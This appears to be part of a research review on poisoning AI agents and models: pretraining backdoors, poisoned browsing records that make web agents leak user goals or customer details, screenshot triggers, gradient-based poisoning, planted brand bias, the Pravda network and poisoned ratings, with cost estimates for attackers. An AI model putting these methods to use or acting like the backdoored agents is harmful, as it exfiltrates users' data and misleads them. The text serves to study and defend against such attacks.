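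Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker may need only one success. This is reasonable for judging the risk to a provider. If agents met the rare trigger 100,000 times, a 1.8% rate would produce about 1,800 malicious commands. The single-try rate is more relevant to a person deciding whether to let an agent handle one job.

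### Why statements worked better than demonstrations

False statements work better than demonstrations, even though demonstrations show the model exactly what to do. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response, which later conversations can overwrite by teaching different responses in similar situations. A statement teaches something more like a belief, information the model uses in many contexts. Clean examples of command-line work teach the agent how to use its tools without contradicting the false fact, so the agent can still draw on it when choosing a command.

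The backdoor carried over to file paths that were not in the poison. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter agents trained on statements scored 92.0% on these paths and 92.2% on paths that were in the poison. However, all the paths contained the same company name, so the agents may only have linked that name to the command.

The experiment did not test the explanation directly. The poison also used 50 writing styles for statements and 20 for demonstrations, which may account for part of the gap.

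Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Believe It or Not* that documents can give a model something like a belief. They fine-tuned models on invented documents that treated false claims as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. One model later used the wrong temperature to estimate a bakery's equipment costs, though the question didn't mention it. The models often maintained the false claims even after reasoning at length or when another model argued against them.

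Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much more fragile. A false claim about how a company sets up its computers probably contradicts nothing the model knows, so it may be relatively easy to plant. However, Slocum and colleagues trained finished models on concentrated sets of documents, while an attacker on the web would have to rely on a tiny share of the pretraining text.

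Documents can also change what a model learns from later, clean examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same preferences about cheese. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in unrelated areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and economics. The researchers developed the method to make models behave better, but the result suggests why clean fine-tuning data may not cancel what a model read earlier.

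A result from a larger model suggests the opposite. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents, many of them fictional, about AI systems that misbehave. The model then gave worse answers to questions that resembled the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. The documents made no clear difference when researchers tested the model as an agent.

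That experiment planted a general tendency with no trigger, which clean training may correct more easily than a behaviour that stays hidden throughout that training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the 92.7% would hold for a commercial model with much heavier post-training.

### How many web pages the attack would need

Hu and colleagues' main experiment used roughly 500,000 documents averaging about 200 tokens each, which comes to 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Zhang and colleagues had argued that an attacker could control that share of a corpus through Wikipedia alone. They multiplied the estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker could alter by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an older open corpus, which gives just under 0.3%. The argument doesn't work for the newer Dolma 3 corpus, where even an attacker who controlled all of Wikipedia would control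 less than 0.1% of the documents.

For comments on ordinary websites, the 0.13% chance that an attempt reaches the corpus gives

$$\frac{500{,}000}{0.0013} \approx 385 \text{ million pages}$$

Most pages have nowhere to comment, so this comes to about 13 million posted comments. The smallest dose that had any effect after all the post-training of a 4-billion-parameter agent was 2,500 documents, which would take

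$$\frac{2{,}500}{0.0013} \approx 1.9 \text{ million pages}$$

or about 65,000 comments. A spammer could plausibly manage this, but would get little for the effort. In the one run at this dose, which used the rare trigger, the 1.4% success rate on the 32-try measure corresponded to only 0.07% of individual answers, or about one in 1,400.

The number of pages an attacker would need is much less certain for the more dangerous ordinary trigger. Hu and colleagues tested it at 4 billion parameters with 250 documents, which had no effect, and with about 500,000, which nearly always worked on the 32-try measure, but they tested no amounts in between. If 20,000 documents were enough, the attack would need about 15 million pages rather than 385 million.

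Like the earlier figure of 190,000 pages, these counts are rough because they combine results from experiments that differ. The comments behind the 0.13% estimate were about a quarter as long as Hu and colleagues' documents. Hu and colleagues also added their poison to an already filtered corpus, so they didn't test whether it would get through the filters. Many websites might also treat a comment containing a command and a web address as spam and block it.

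Attackers would face another obstacle if developers rewrote web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, an artificial trigger survived in only 6.7% of pages. Statements with an ordinary trigger should survive more often, but the attacker's exact web address would also have to survive, and the study did not test that.

The calculation also assumes that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents. If it depends on their share of the training data instead, an attacker would need about five million documents for every trillion tokens, and commercial developers train on trillions of tokens. The results of Hu and colleagues' smaller runs were too erratic to show which matters.

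An attacker could also publish whole pages on their own websites, where they control all the text. This might take far fewer pages than an attack through comments, provided that crawlers collected the pages and filters kept them.

### From the command line to a browser

Some of a browser agent's actions, such as opening a particular web address or typing it into a form, require it to reproduce a fixed piece of text, as the planted command in this experiment did. Putting the wrong water filter in a basket is harder, because the right place to click differs from page to page. Hu and colleagues did not test behaviours that an agent must adapt to its surroundings, and they say it is unknown whether poisoning can plant them as durably.

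A rare trigger should be easier to plant against a browser agent, which constantly reads pages written by strangers, though this trigger was much weaker than the other. A brand or bank name could serve as an ordinary trigger and would appear without the attacker's help. But well-known names also appear in a lot of clean text with no command attached, which might weaken the link the poisoned text is meant to teach. A company's name in a file path is much less common on the web.

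The possible damage also depends on the type of agent. If a command-line agent runs the attacker's script, the attacker may gain control of the whole computer. A browser agent usually can't run programs outside the browser, but it may be signed in to the user's email, bank and shops. In either case, the harmful step has to pass through the software that carries out the agent's actions. Hu and colleagues consider checking it there more practical than guaranteeing clean data.

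The agents in the study were also far simpler than commercial ones. They answered in a single step, and the 4-billion-parameter versions trained on statements matched the reference command exactly in only 11.5% of test tasks. As 凤凰网 notes, the results don't show that any commercial agent has such a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues created backdoors in agents that browse the web, but they did it by poisoning the data for fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining. No published experiment appears to have followed poisoned text from pretraining to a harmful click in a browser.

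## Poisoning the browsing records that train web agents

An attacker can influence an agent's behaviour more directly through browsing records than through web text, because the records teach the model which action to take on which page. Developers train on them after pretraining, so less clean training follows that could weaken the poison's effect. Sets of records are also small compared with a pretraining corpus, so a few hundred poisoned steps can make up a noticeable share of the data.

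### How developers produce the records

For their web experiments, Boisvert and colleagues used NNetNav, a published method that needs no human demonstrations. Hundreds of copies of a teacher model explore websites, each with a different invented personality so that they behave differently. The teacher was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The explorers start without a task. Every four steps, up to a limit of 40, another copy of the model reads a summary of what an explorer has done and writes a goal that would explain it, such as looking up a particular order. Another copy scores how well the actions fit the goal, and the developer keeps only the records with high scores.

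The developer then fine-tunes a smaller student model on what remains. For each record, training lowers

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, o_t)$$

where $g$ is the goal, $o_t$ is the page the teacher saw at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it took there. This makes the recorded action more likely whether or not it was a good one. If the teacher sent a customer's address to a stranger at step seven, the student learns to do the same on similar pages.

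Microsoft, which makes the Edge browser, has described its own version of this process. *Fara-7B* (2025) presents an automated system that proposes web tasks, carries them out and checks the results for less than a dollar per task. Microsoft used the records to train a 7-billion-parameter model that works from screenshots. It is unclear whether the company trains the Copilot assistant in Edge this way.

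Open research projects follow much the same pattern. *MolmoWeb* (2026) combines model-generated records with human demonstrations, for which a purpose-built Chrome extension recorded people's clicks and typing. *Weblica* (2026) collected 51,700 records from a 32-billion-parameter teacher model. Both projects kept only the generated records that a language model judged successful.

These judges make mistakes. The one in *Weblica* agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time, and the one in *Probe to Act* (2026) agreed with programmed checks of the outcome 83% of the time. But even a perfect judge of success could let poison through, because it only checks whether the agent finished the task. It would accept a record in which the agent finds the right order and also leaks the customer's details.

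The choice of websites affects who could poison the browsing records. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) started from a list of the 1,000 most popular safe sites. An outsider could probably tamper only with user-submitted content on these sites, such as reviews and product listings. *BrowserForge* (2026) describes a way to turn unsupervised pages from the open web into training data, which would expose the collection to many more potential attackers. *WebWorld* (2026), a simulator of the web for training agents, took its web addresses from the records of pretraining corpora. Such lists could include expired domains that anyone can now register, a weakness that Carlini and colleagues found in image datasets.

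### Records that an attacker supplies

Early experiments on agents poisoned a large share of the training data. BadAgent, a 2024 study, made web-browsing and shopping agents click a malicious element or buy a product of the attacker's choice, with success rates above 85%. It used no more than 500 malicious examples, but in the main experiments these made up half of the fine-tuning data, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

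Boisvert and colleagues used two standard benchmarks to look for the smallest amount of poisoned data that works. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on self-hosted websites. The agent in this study read each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline like those browsers provide for screen readers. τ-Bench has no web pages, and its agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, talking to a simulated customer and calling software tools, for example to look up an order.

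To poison the web data, the researchers copied some of the 45,000 steps in a public NNetNav dataset. They added a hidden element with harmless-looking text to each copied page, which a person would not see but the text outline includes. They then replaced the correct action with one that sent the user's goal to an outside server. For τ-Bench, they put the trigger into the information a tool returned and followed it with a call that leaked the customer's details, after which the agent finished the job.

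| Setting | Poisoned samples | Share of data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 225 | 0.5% | lowest number with any effect |
| Web | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |
| Tool use | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Tool use | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Tool use | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |

(A sample is a single step in the web data and a whole conversation in the tool-use data.)

In tool use, 20 extra samples took the backdoor from almost never working to almost always working. A developer who removes half the poison might therefore eliminate the backdoor or make no difference, depending on whether the amount left is still above the threshold. These thresholds are approximate, because the team ran only two or three trials per setting and the *SilentCall* experiments showed that results near a threshold vary widely by chance.

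Larger models were no safer. When 5% of the tool-use data was poisoned, the attack success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The backdoor could also carry over to a different job. After training on poisoned records from the shop, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of triggered tests as an airline agent, compared with 1% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

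Boisvert and colleagues say that poisoned agents complete as many tasks as cleanly trained ones, but their tool-use figures for the 7-billion-parameter model only roughly support this. The model completed 22.6% of tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after clean fine-tuning, and 35.4% when 5% of the data was poisoned. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so some of the difference between the clean and poisoned results may be chance. With 50% of the data poisoned, the model completed 39.1% of tasks, which also suggests that more poison does not steadily reduce performance.

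The developer would be unlikely to notice a drop of this size. Without knowing which records are poisoned, they have no clean version of the agent and can only compare the poisoned one with the model from before fine-tuning, which performs much worse. On WebArena, one model completed 0.6% of tasks before training and 17% after training on data that was 25% poisoned. The data filters and run-time guards that the team tried mostly failed to expose the attack, and retraining on clean data did not remove it.

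A success rate of 17% is poor by current standards, and the experiments don't show how a much more capable agent would respond. The researchers also gave their agent an extra action that let it send any data to any web address. They point out that many business agents have such tools, and that an agent without one could do other damage, such as emailing confidential material or changing permissions.

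The researchers also tested an attack better suited to an ordinary browser, in which the trigger makes the agent open an attacker-controlled website. At a 5% poisoning rate, this worked in 69% of tests. Judging by the published sample, the agent's standing instructions restricted it to a list of sites, so the training seems to have overridden an explicit rule. But the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, because it usually can't finish a task after going to the wrong site. A leak is much harder to notice than a redirection because it adds only one step and the agent can still finish the task.

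### Ordinary text makes a better trigger

The wording of the trigger made a large difference. On web tasks, Boisvert and colleagues compared a passage of ordinary prose with a string of random-looking identifiers, using a short and a long version of each.

| Trigger | 5% poison | 25% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, 100 tokens | 98.2% | about 100% |
| Prose, 500 tokens | 90.9% | about 100% |
| Random-looking, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
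| Random-looking, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

Their explanation is that random strings lack the patterns of natural language, so the model needs more examples to connect them with an action. But raising the share of poisoned examples from 5% to 25% cut the task completion rate of the agent with the short random trigger from 21.6% to 11.4%. The trigger's length had no consistent effect.

Hu and colleagues found a similar difference at the command line, where a company's name worked far better as a trigger than a run of unusual characters. A filter that searches training data for strange strings would therefore catch the weaker kind of trigger and miss the stronger one. But the web comparison used prose on a single subject, and it doesn't show whether other text on that subject would also activate the backdoor. If so, the agent would sometimes misbehave on harmless pages, and the developer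 would be more likely to discover the backdoor.

### Pages that poison the records

An attacker who uses environment poisoning only needs to control a page that the teacher visits. The attack works only if the teacher follows the page's hidden instructions and the resulting record gets past the models that label and score it.

Boisvert and colleagues ran the whole process on WebArena with the NNetNav method. They inserted the instructions into pages that the teacher, Llama-3.1-70B, encountered, which poisoned 1,242 of the dataset's roughly 54,000 steps (2.3%). After training, the student, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked the user's goal in 91.65% of tests. In the τ-Bench version, the attacker controlled one of the teacher's tools and hid the instructions in its replies. This poisoned 200 of 4,000 samples, and the student leaked data in every test.

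Prompt injection explains only part of these results. In both experiments, the trigger was the same text that had fooled the teacher, and a model might obey that text without any special training, so the researchers also tried it on the student models before fine-tuning. The web student obeyed in 41% of tests and the tool-use student in 17%. Fine-tuning on the poisoned records more than doubled the first rate and multiplied the second by almost six.

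So the attack changes the model, but the attacker still has to place those instructions where the finished agent will read them, and a filter for injected instructions might block them. Directly poisoning the records is a greater threat because it can create a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger. Environment poisoning might also create such a backdoor if the attacker put innocuous text beside the instructions and the student learned to react to that text alone, but the experiments did not test this.

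The 41% figure is also a weak baseline because the web student completed only 0.6% of its tasks before fine-tuning and may often have failed to produce any valid action. Part of the rise to 91.65% could come from learning to operate a browser, which clean records would also have taught it. A student trained on clean records would have been a fairer comparison. The tool-use result is more convincing because that student could already complete 22.6% of its tasks and still obeyed only 17% of the time.

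Suppose a developer collects 54,000 steps spread evenly over 1,000 sites, or about 54 steps per site. If direct poisoning is a guide, an attacker needs at least 225 poisoned steps for any effect and about 450 for a reliable backdoor. That means controlling pages throughout roughly five sites for the first and nine for the second. The real numbers would be higher, because the teacher won't always follow the attacker's instructions and the judge will discard some records. But if the number of poisoned steps matters more than their share, as in pretraining, larger collections make the attack easier. In a run ten times as long, one site would supply 540 steps, more than the 450 needed for a reliable backdoor in this estimate.

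Poisoned records can also compromise an agent without any fine-tuning. Some agents turn records of past work into written procedures, called skills, and load them when a similar job comes up. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which an outsider influences the records that become a skill, so that the skill misdirects the agent only when a trigger is present. The model's weights don't change, so the remedy is to delete the skill.

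### Two records and a $690 shoe

Muhamed and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a shopping agent can learn a backdoor from just two records. They used WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million real products, and an agent based on a 4-billion-parameter model. Each poisoned record began with a genuine request for sneakers, but the agent then went straight to a particular $690 designer pair and bought it. The researchers fine-tuned the agent on two of these records mixed with 200 clean shopping records.

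The trigger was an ordinary request for sneakers. The backdoor was meant to make the agent buy the $690 pair whatever size, colour or budget the user gave. No page had to contain a special phrase, so there was nothing for a filter on web content to detect.

The researchers tested 750 random pairs of poisoned records from a pool of 200. The median attack success rate was zero, the average was 8.5%, and the best pair reached 84%. They then trained a small model on these results to predict which of the 19,900 possible pairs would work best, and one of its top ten choices reached 91%. To repeat the search, an attacker would need hundreds of hours on a high-end AI chip and a good imitation of the victim's training set-up.

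The attack might be weaker in practice than it looked in the experiment. The researchers counted a success whenever the shoe's name appeared in the session, even if the agent didn't buy it. The model was also trained on each poisoned record 30 times. The two poisoned records made up 1% of the 202 in the training data. The same share of a collection the size of *Weblica*'s would be more than 500 records, and the experiment doesn't show whether two would be enough there. A shopper who had to approve the payment would also probably notice the price.

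### Backdoors in agents that read screenshots

Many newer agents, including the one in *Fara-7B*, look at a screenshot of the page and choose a point on it to click. An attacker can use something in the screenshot as the trigger. In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with five kinds of visual backdoor, each time poisoning 10% of the training steps. The triggers included a small icon in a corner, a banner, and a faint pattern over the whole screen. They tested each kind on 1,000 steps with the trigger present, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 858 to 1,000 of them. On screens without a trigger, it chose the right action about 86% of the time, the same as a clean model.

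*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that adapts to different page layouts, since one that always clicks the same spot would be of limited use on the web. The researchers poisoned grounding data, which teaches a model to find things on a screen. Each example consists of a screenshot, a description such as "the search button", and the coordinates of that item. In 10% of the examples, they added a patch of visual noise, 20 pixels square, at a random position and replaced the item's coordinates with those of the patch. The model learned to click the patch wherever it was, regardless of which item it was asked to find.

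Across phone, desktop and web screens, the attack worked about 94% of the time on a 2-billion-parameter model and 95% on one with 7 billion. Accuracy on clean screens hardly changed. The attack succeeded least often on web screens, at 88%, and worked 97% of the time on desktop screens, even though the training data contained none. Ye and colleagues also got the attack to work with patches too faint for people to see.

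In the water filter example, a seller could hide such a patch in a product photo, and the agent would click on that product even if it had correctly decided to buy another. Hu and colleagues left open whether an agent could learn from poisoned pretraining text to adapt a harmful action to its surroundings. *VisualTrap* shows that an agent can learn at least a simple version of this from poisoned grounding data, though the attacker needs to poison a much larger share of the training data.

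A reviewer could notice the wrong answers in *VisualTrap* by comparing the screenshots with their coordinates. *Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on phone agents that avoids this problem. Its poisoned examples keep the original instructions and correct actions, and change only the pixels of the screenshots, by at most about 3% of the brightness range.

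The method relies on gradients. The gradient of a training example describes how the weights would have to change for the model to fit that example better. The attacker first writes down a target example, in which a screen with the trigger leads to the harmful action, and calculates its gradient. This example never goes into the training data. Instead, the attacker adjusts the pixels of $P$ innocent screenshots to reduce

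$$1 - \cos\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{target}},\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L_i\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the training loss on the altered screenshot $i$. The value is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the innocent-looking examples then moves the weights roughly as the harmful example would have done. The best configuration reached an attack success rate of 94.67%. To calculate the gradients, the attacker needs a copy of the base model that the developer will fine-tune. That is realistic for open models, but not for a company that starts from its own private one.

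Other visual attacks require the attacker to control the training and then pass on the finished model. In *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the icons of ordinary apps in phone notifications as triggers, with a different action for each icon. An attacker could set off the backdoor remotely by sending the victim a message or friend request. Ordinary poisoning did not work well because the icons are tiny and look alike, so the team added a training stage that taught the model to tell them apart. The attack then succeeded more than 90% of the time across ten phone operations.

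Some backdoors remain inactive when a developer tests the model, even if the test includes the right trigger. One type of poisoning takes effect only after the developer has fine-tuned the model on their own data, and *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) extends it to screen-reading agents. In *EvolvAttack*, Zou, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to a visual trigger only when the agent's stored memory already contained examples of the malicious action. With an empty memory, the trigger worked in 0.5% of tests.

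A new agent therefore seems safe, but it occasionally performs the malicious action by chance when it sees the trigger. The agent saves that action to its memory, which makes it more likely to repeat it, and each repetition adds another example. Within 100 interactions, the attack's success rate exceeded 95%. Clearing the memory once did not stop the attack, because the original tendency remained in the weights. Zou and colleagues put the trigger into 15% of the training examples, a large share for an outsider to supply, and tested the attack on replayed screenshots instead of live websites.

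## Biasing answers through planted claims, user ratings and browsing data

Unlike a backdoor, a bias needs no trigger, so it can affect every relevant answer. If poisoned data has taught a model to favour one maker of water filters, everyone who asks an AI browser to recommend a filter gets a slightly skewed answer, and an agent shopping for them may add that maker's product to the basket.

Testers can look for a bias without knowing any secret phrase, but they may not recognise it when they find it. A model could also have learned to prefer a brand from thousands of honest reviews, and the answer looks the same either way. Researchers therefore measure a planted bias by comparison with a model that never saw the poison:

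$$\Delta = P_{\text{poisoned}}(A \text{ over } B) - P_{\text{clean}}(A \text{ over } B)$$

Here $P$ is how often each model favours brand A over brand B. Outside an experiment, the clean model is usually unavailable, so the second term can't be measured.

### Planted preferences between brands

Graf and colleagues made this comparison with three pairs of names: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first name, giving reasons such as safety, comfort or cost. They put 40 of these into the pretraining data, repeated many times, and kept 20 for testing.

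The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the team trained them on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poisoned text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The team then fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety examples. To score a model, they compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

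The clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored when poison made up 0.1% of the data.

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
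| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining shifted all the models by about the same amount, but clean fine-tuning removed most of the shift from the larger ones. The last two figures in the third column are close to zero, given that there were only 20 test questions per pair of names. The wording of the poison made little difference before fine-tuning. Afterward, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about two points of the shift if the planted text labeled the question and the answer, and none if it read as ordinary prose.

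The number of poisoned tokens seems to matter more than their share of the training data. At a share of 0.01%, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At a tenth of that share, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. This matches what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, though Graf and colleagues did not design their experiment to test it.

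At the lowest dose, the largest model was trained on roughly 520,000 poisoned tokens, or about 10,000 short comments. An attempted comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus, so an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages and post about 260,000 comments to plant that many. The resulting shift would be 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 after fine-tuning.

We can't yet conclude that large commercial models are safe. Zhang and colleagues found that a planted preference for a product survived fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues measured probabilities, not the recommendations a user would read, and their largest model is tiny by current standards.

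### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to bias chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. It had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to the language-model paper *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people read them; The Decoder noted that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Several research groups concluded that the intended audience was AI models, and the tactic became known as "LLM grooming".

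A network like this could influence a chatbot in two ways. The chatbot might find a Pravda page during a web search and use it in an answer. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the provider can stop it by blocking the site. Or a developer might train a model on the pages, so that their claims affect answers even when the model doesn't search the web. News coverage has often blurred the difference. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline but quotes NewsGuard, the company behind the study, on "retrieved data".

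The most alarming figure comes from a March 2025 report by NewsGuard. The company tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised that report for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false. On 22 April 2025, they ran their own test from Manchester and Bern, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times per chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but just four of those used the link to support disinformation.

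All 34 answers came from narrowly worded questions about matters that hardly anyone except the Pravda sites had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the answers to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable material. They argue that if the network had changed the models more broadly, its sites should also have appeared in answers to general questions.

That argument works better against the idea that Pravda dominates search results than against the idea that its claims are in the weights, because a model trained on Pravda articles could repeat a claim without linking to anything. The chatbots in the test could also search the web, so it's impossible to tell from the answers whether a claim came from search or training. Still, the low rate of false answers suggests that neither route had much effect on these four products in spring 2025.

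Later tests of retrieval also found few links to Pravda sites. In May 2026, the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation put 675 news queries to five AI systems and got more than 4,800 links to sources. Seven of them, all from Claude, led to Pravda sites, Neuhann reported in *Verzerrte Wahrheit?* for the German broadcaster ZDF. Another German broadcaster, NDR, found the network cited in answers to two of 30 queries, according to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. By then, the German Pravda site had published more than 800,000 articles.

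### Whether its claims have entered the weights

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, takes the most direct look at training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network's English site and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Pravda publishes a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to crawl.

Even 40,000 pages are a tiny share of an archive that gains about two billion pages with each monthly release, and developers then discard most of what they collect. DFRLab tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta without chat training, had learned. It gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model reproduced a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had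 archived that article, a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine, at least 17 times.

The same test can't settle the question for Pravda, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles after that. DFRLab showed only that Pravda pages are available to developers and that one large model memorised a different piece of Russian propaganda, but it presents these results as proof that training data "has already been compromised".

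DFRLab's other results show that such material often leaves no detectable trace in a model. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites, were missing from Common Crawl because they load through scripts, which the crawler doesn't run. Press releases on the same sites load without scripts, and the model had memorised at least one.

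Some developers exclude this material from their training data. The makers of TildeOpen removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They also filtered Russian web text by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine.

The evidence that Russian organisations want to influence AI models is stronger than the evidence that they have succeeded. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents linked to the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions that is separate from the Pravda network. According to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, one plan was to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany and edit at least 100 items a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. An expert quoted in the article thought the agency was really trying to manipulate search engines and,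 through them, chatbots.

### State media as a test of the mechanism

A much larger body of government-controlled text does appear to have shifted commercial models, perhaps without anyone intending it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, combined six studies, most of them about China. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long passages from government-scripted news and an official study app. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the text in the corpus.

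To test cause and effect, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on different sets of Chinese documents, then gave each version ordinary post-training in English. The version trained on only 6,400 scripted news articles gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did a random sample of Chinese web text. The slant therefore came at least partly from the scripted wording and not just from training on more Chinese.

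This bias looks far stronger than the one that remained in Graf and colleagues' larger models, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Waight and colleagues trained a finished base model on a concentrated dose of propaganda in Chinese, a language it had seen little of before. English post-training may also have done less to correct its Chinese answers.

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared translated pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which, and chose the Chinese one as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers also tended to be more favourable to the government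 in the local language where the press was less free. Differences in culture or in what people write online might explain part of this, and the researchers acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

A model's answers are probably easier to influence in smaller languages, because slanted text has less other text to compete with. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data. A user who browses in such a language may get a slanted answer about politics even if the same model answers fairly in English.

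### Which browser makers train on user data

Users also produce training data through their chats, their ratings and sometimes the pages they visit. An attacker can open an account and may be able to poison the model through any of this data that the provider trains on.

Atlas had separate training settings for chats and browsing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a help page from shortly before the browser closed. Chats followed the "Improve the model for everyone" setting in the user's ChatGPT account, which is on by default for personal accounts. When it was on, the training data could include pages the user had attached to a question and any notes from past browsing that informed the conversation. A second setting, "Include web browsing", covered pages the user had only visited. It was off by default and available only when the first setting was on. OpenAI also left out sites that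 block its crawler and did not train on business customers' content.

The account setting should still apply to chats in the ChatGPT desktop application, since it belongs to the account, not the browser. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept the separate choice about visited pages when it moved Atlas's functions to the application.

Other companies have mostly trained on chats unless the user objects. In 2025, Google's "Keep Activity" setting was on by default for adults and let the company use Gemini conversations to improve its models. Perplexity had a similar setting, also on by default. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would train on consumers' Copilot conversations unless they opted out. Companies revise these terms often, so the defaults may have changed. In Firefox, the policy depends on which chatbot the user picks.

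OpenAI's policy has been that it may train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has turned training off.

Browsing data could let an attacker avoid some of the obstacles that planted web pages face. An attacker who turned on a setting like "Include web browsing" and then opened their own pages would send them directly to the provider, without waiting for a crawler, though the provider would presumably still filter them. No published experiment seems to have tried this. In Atlas, the setting was off by default, which limited how much other users' browsing could contribute.

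### Poisoned ratings

Early research on poisoned feedback assumed an attacker with more power than an ordinary user. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that a dishonest worker hired to compare answers could plant a backdoor that made a model obey harmful requests whenever a secret word appeared. The attack applied to preference training with a reward model, which is a separate model that learns to predict the raters' choices. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons damaged the reward model, but the backdoor reached the final chatbot only at around 5%. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Tim Baumgärtner and colleagues instead planted a bias by poisoning 1% to 5% of the comparisons, which made a model mention a chosen name in a positive or negative light.

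In these attacks, the poisoner could write the answers as well as rate them, but a user of an AI browser can only type a request and react to what the model produces. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that this can be enough to poison a model. Their attacker words a request so that the model gives a false answer about half of the time, then clicks thumbs-up on the false answers and thumbs-down on the true ones. GPT-5 produced the false answer in 43% of trials, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily refuse such requests.

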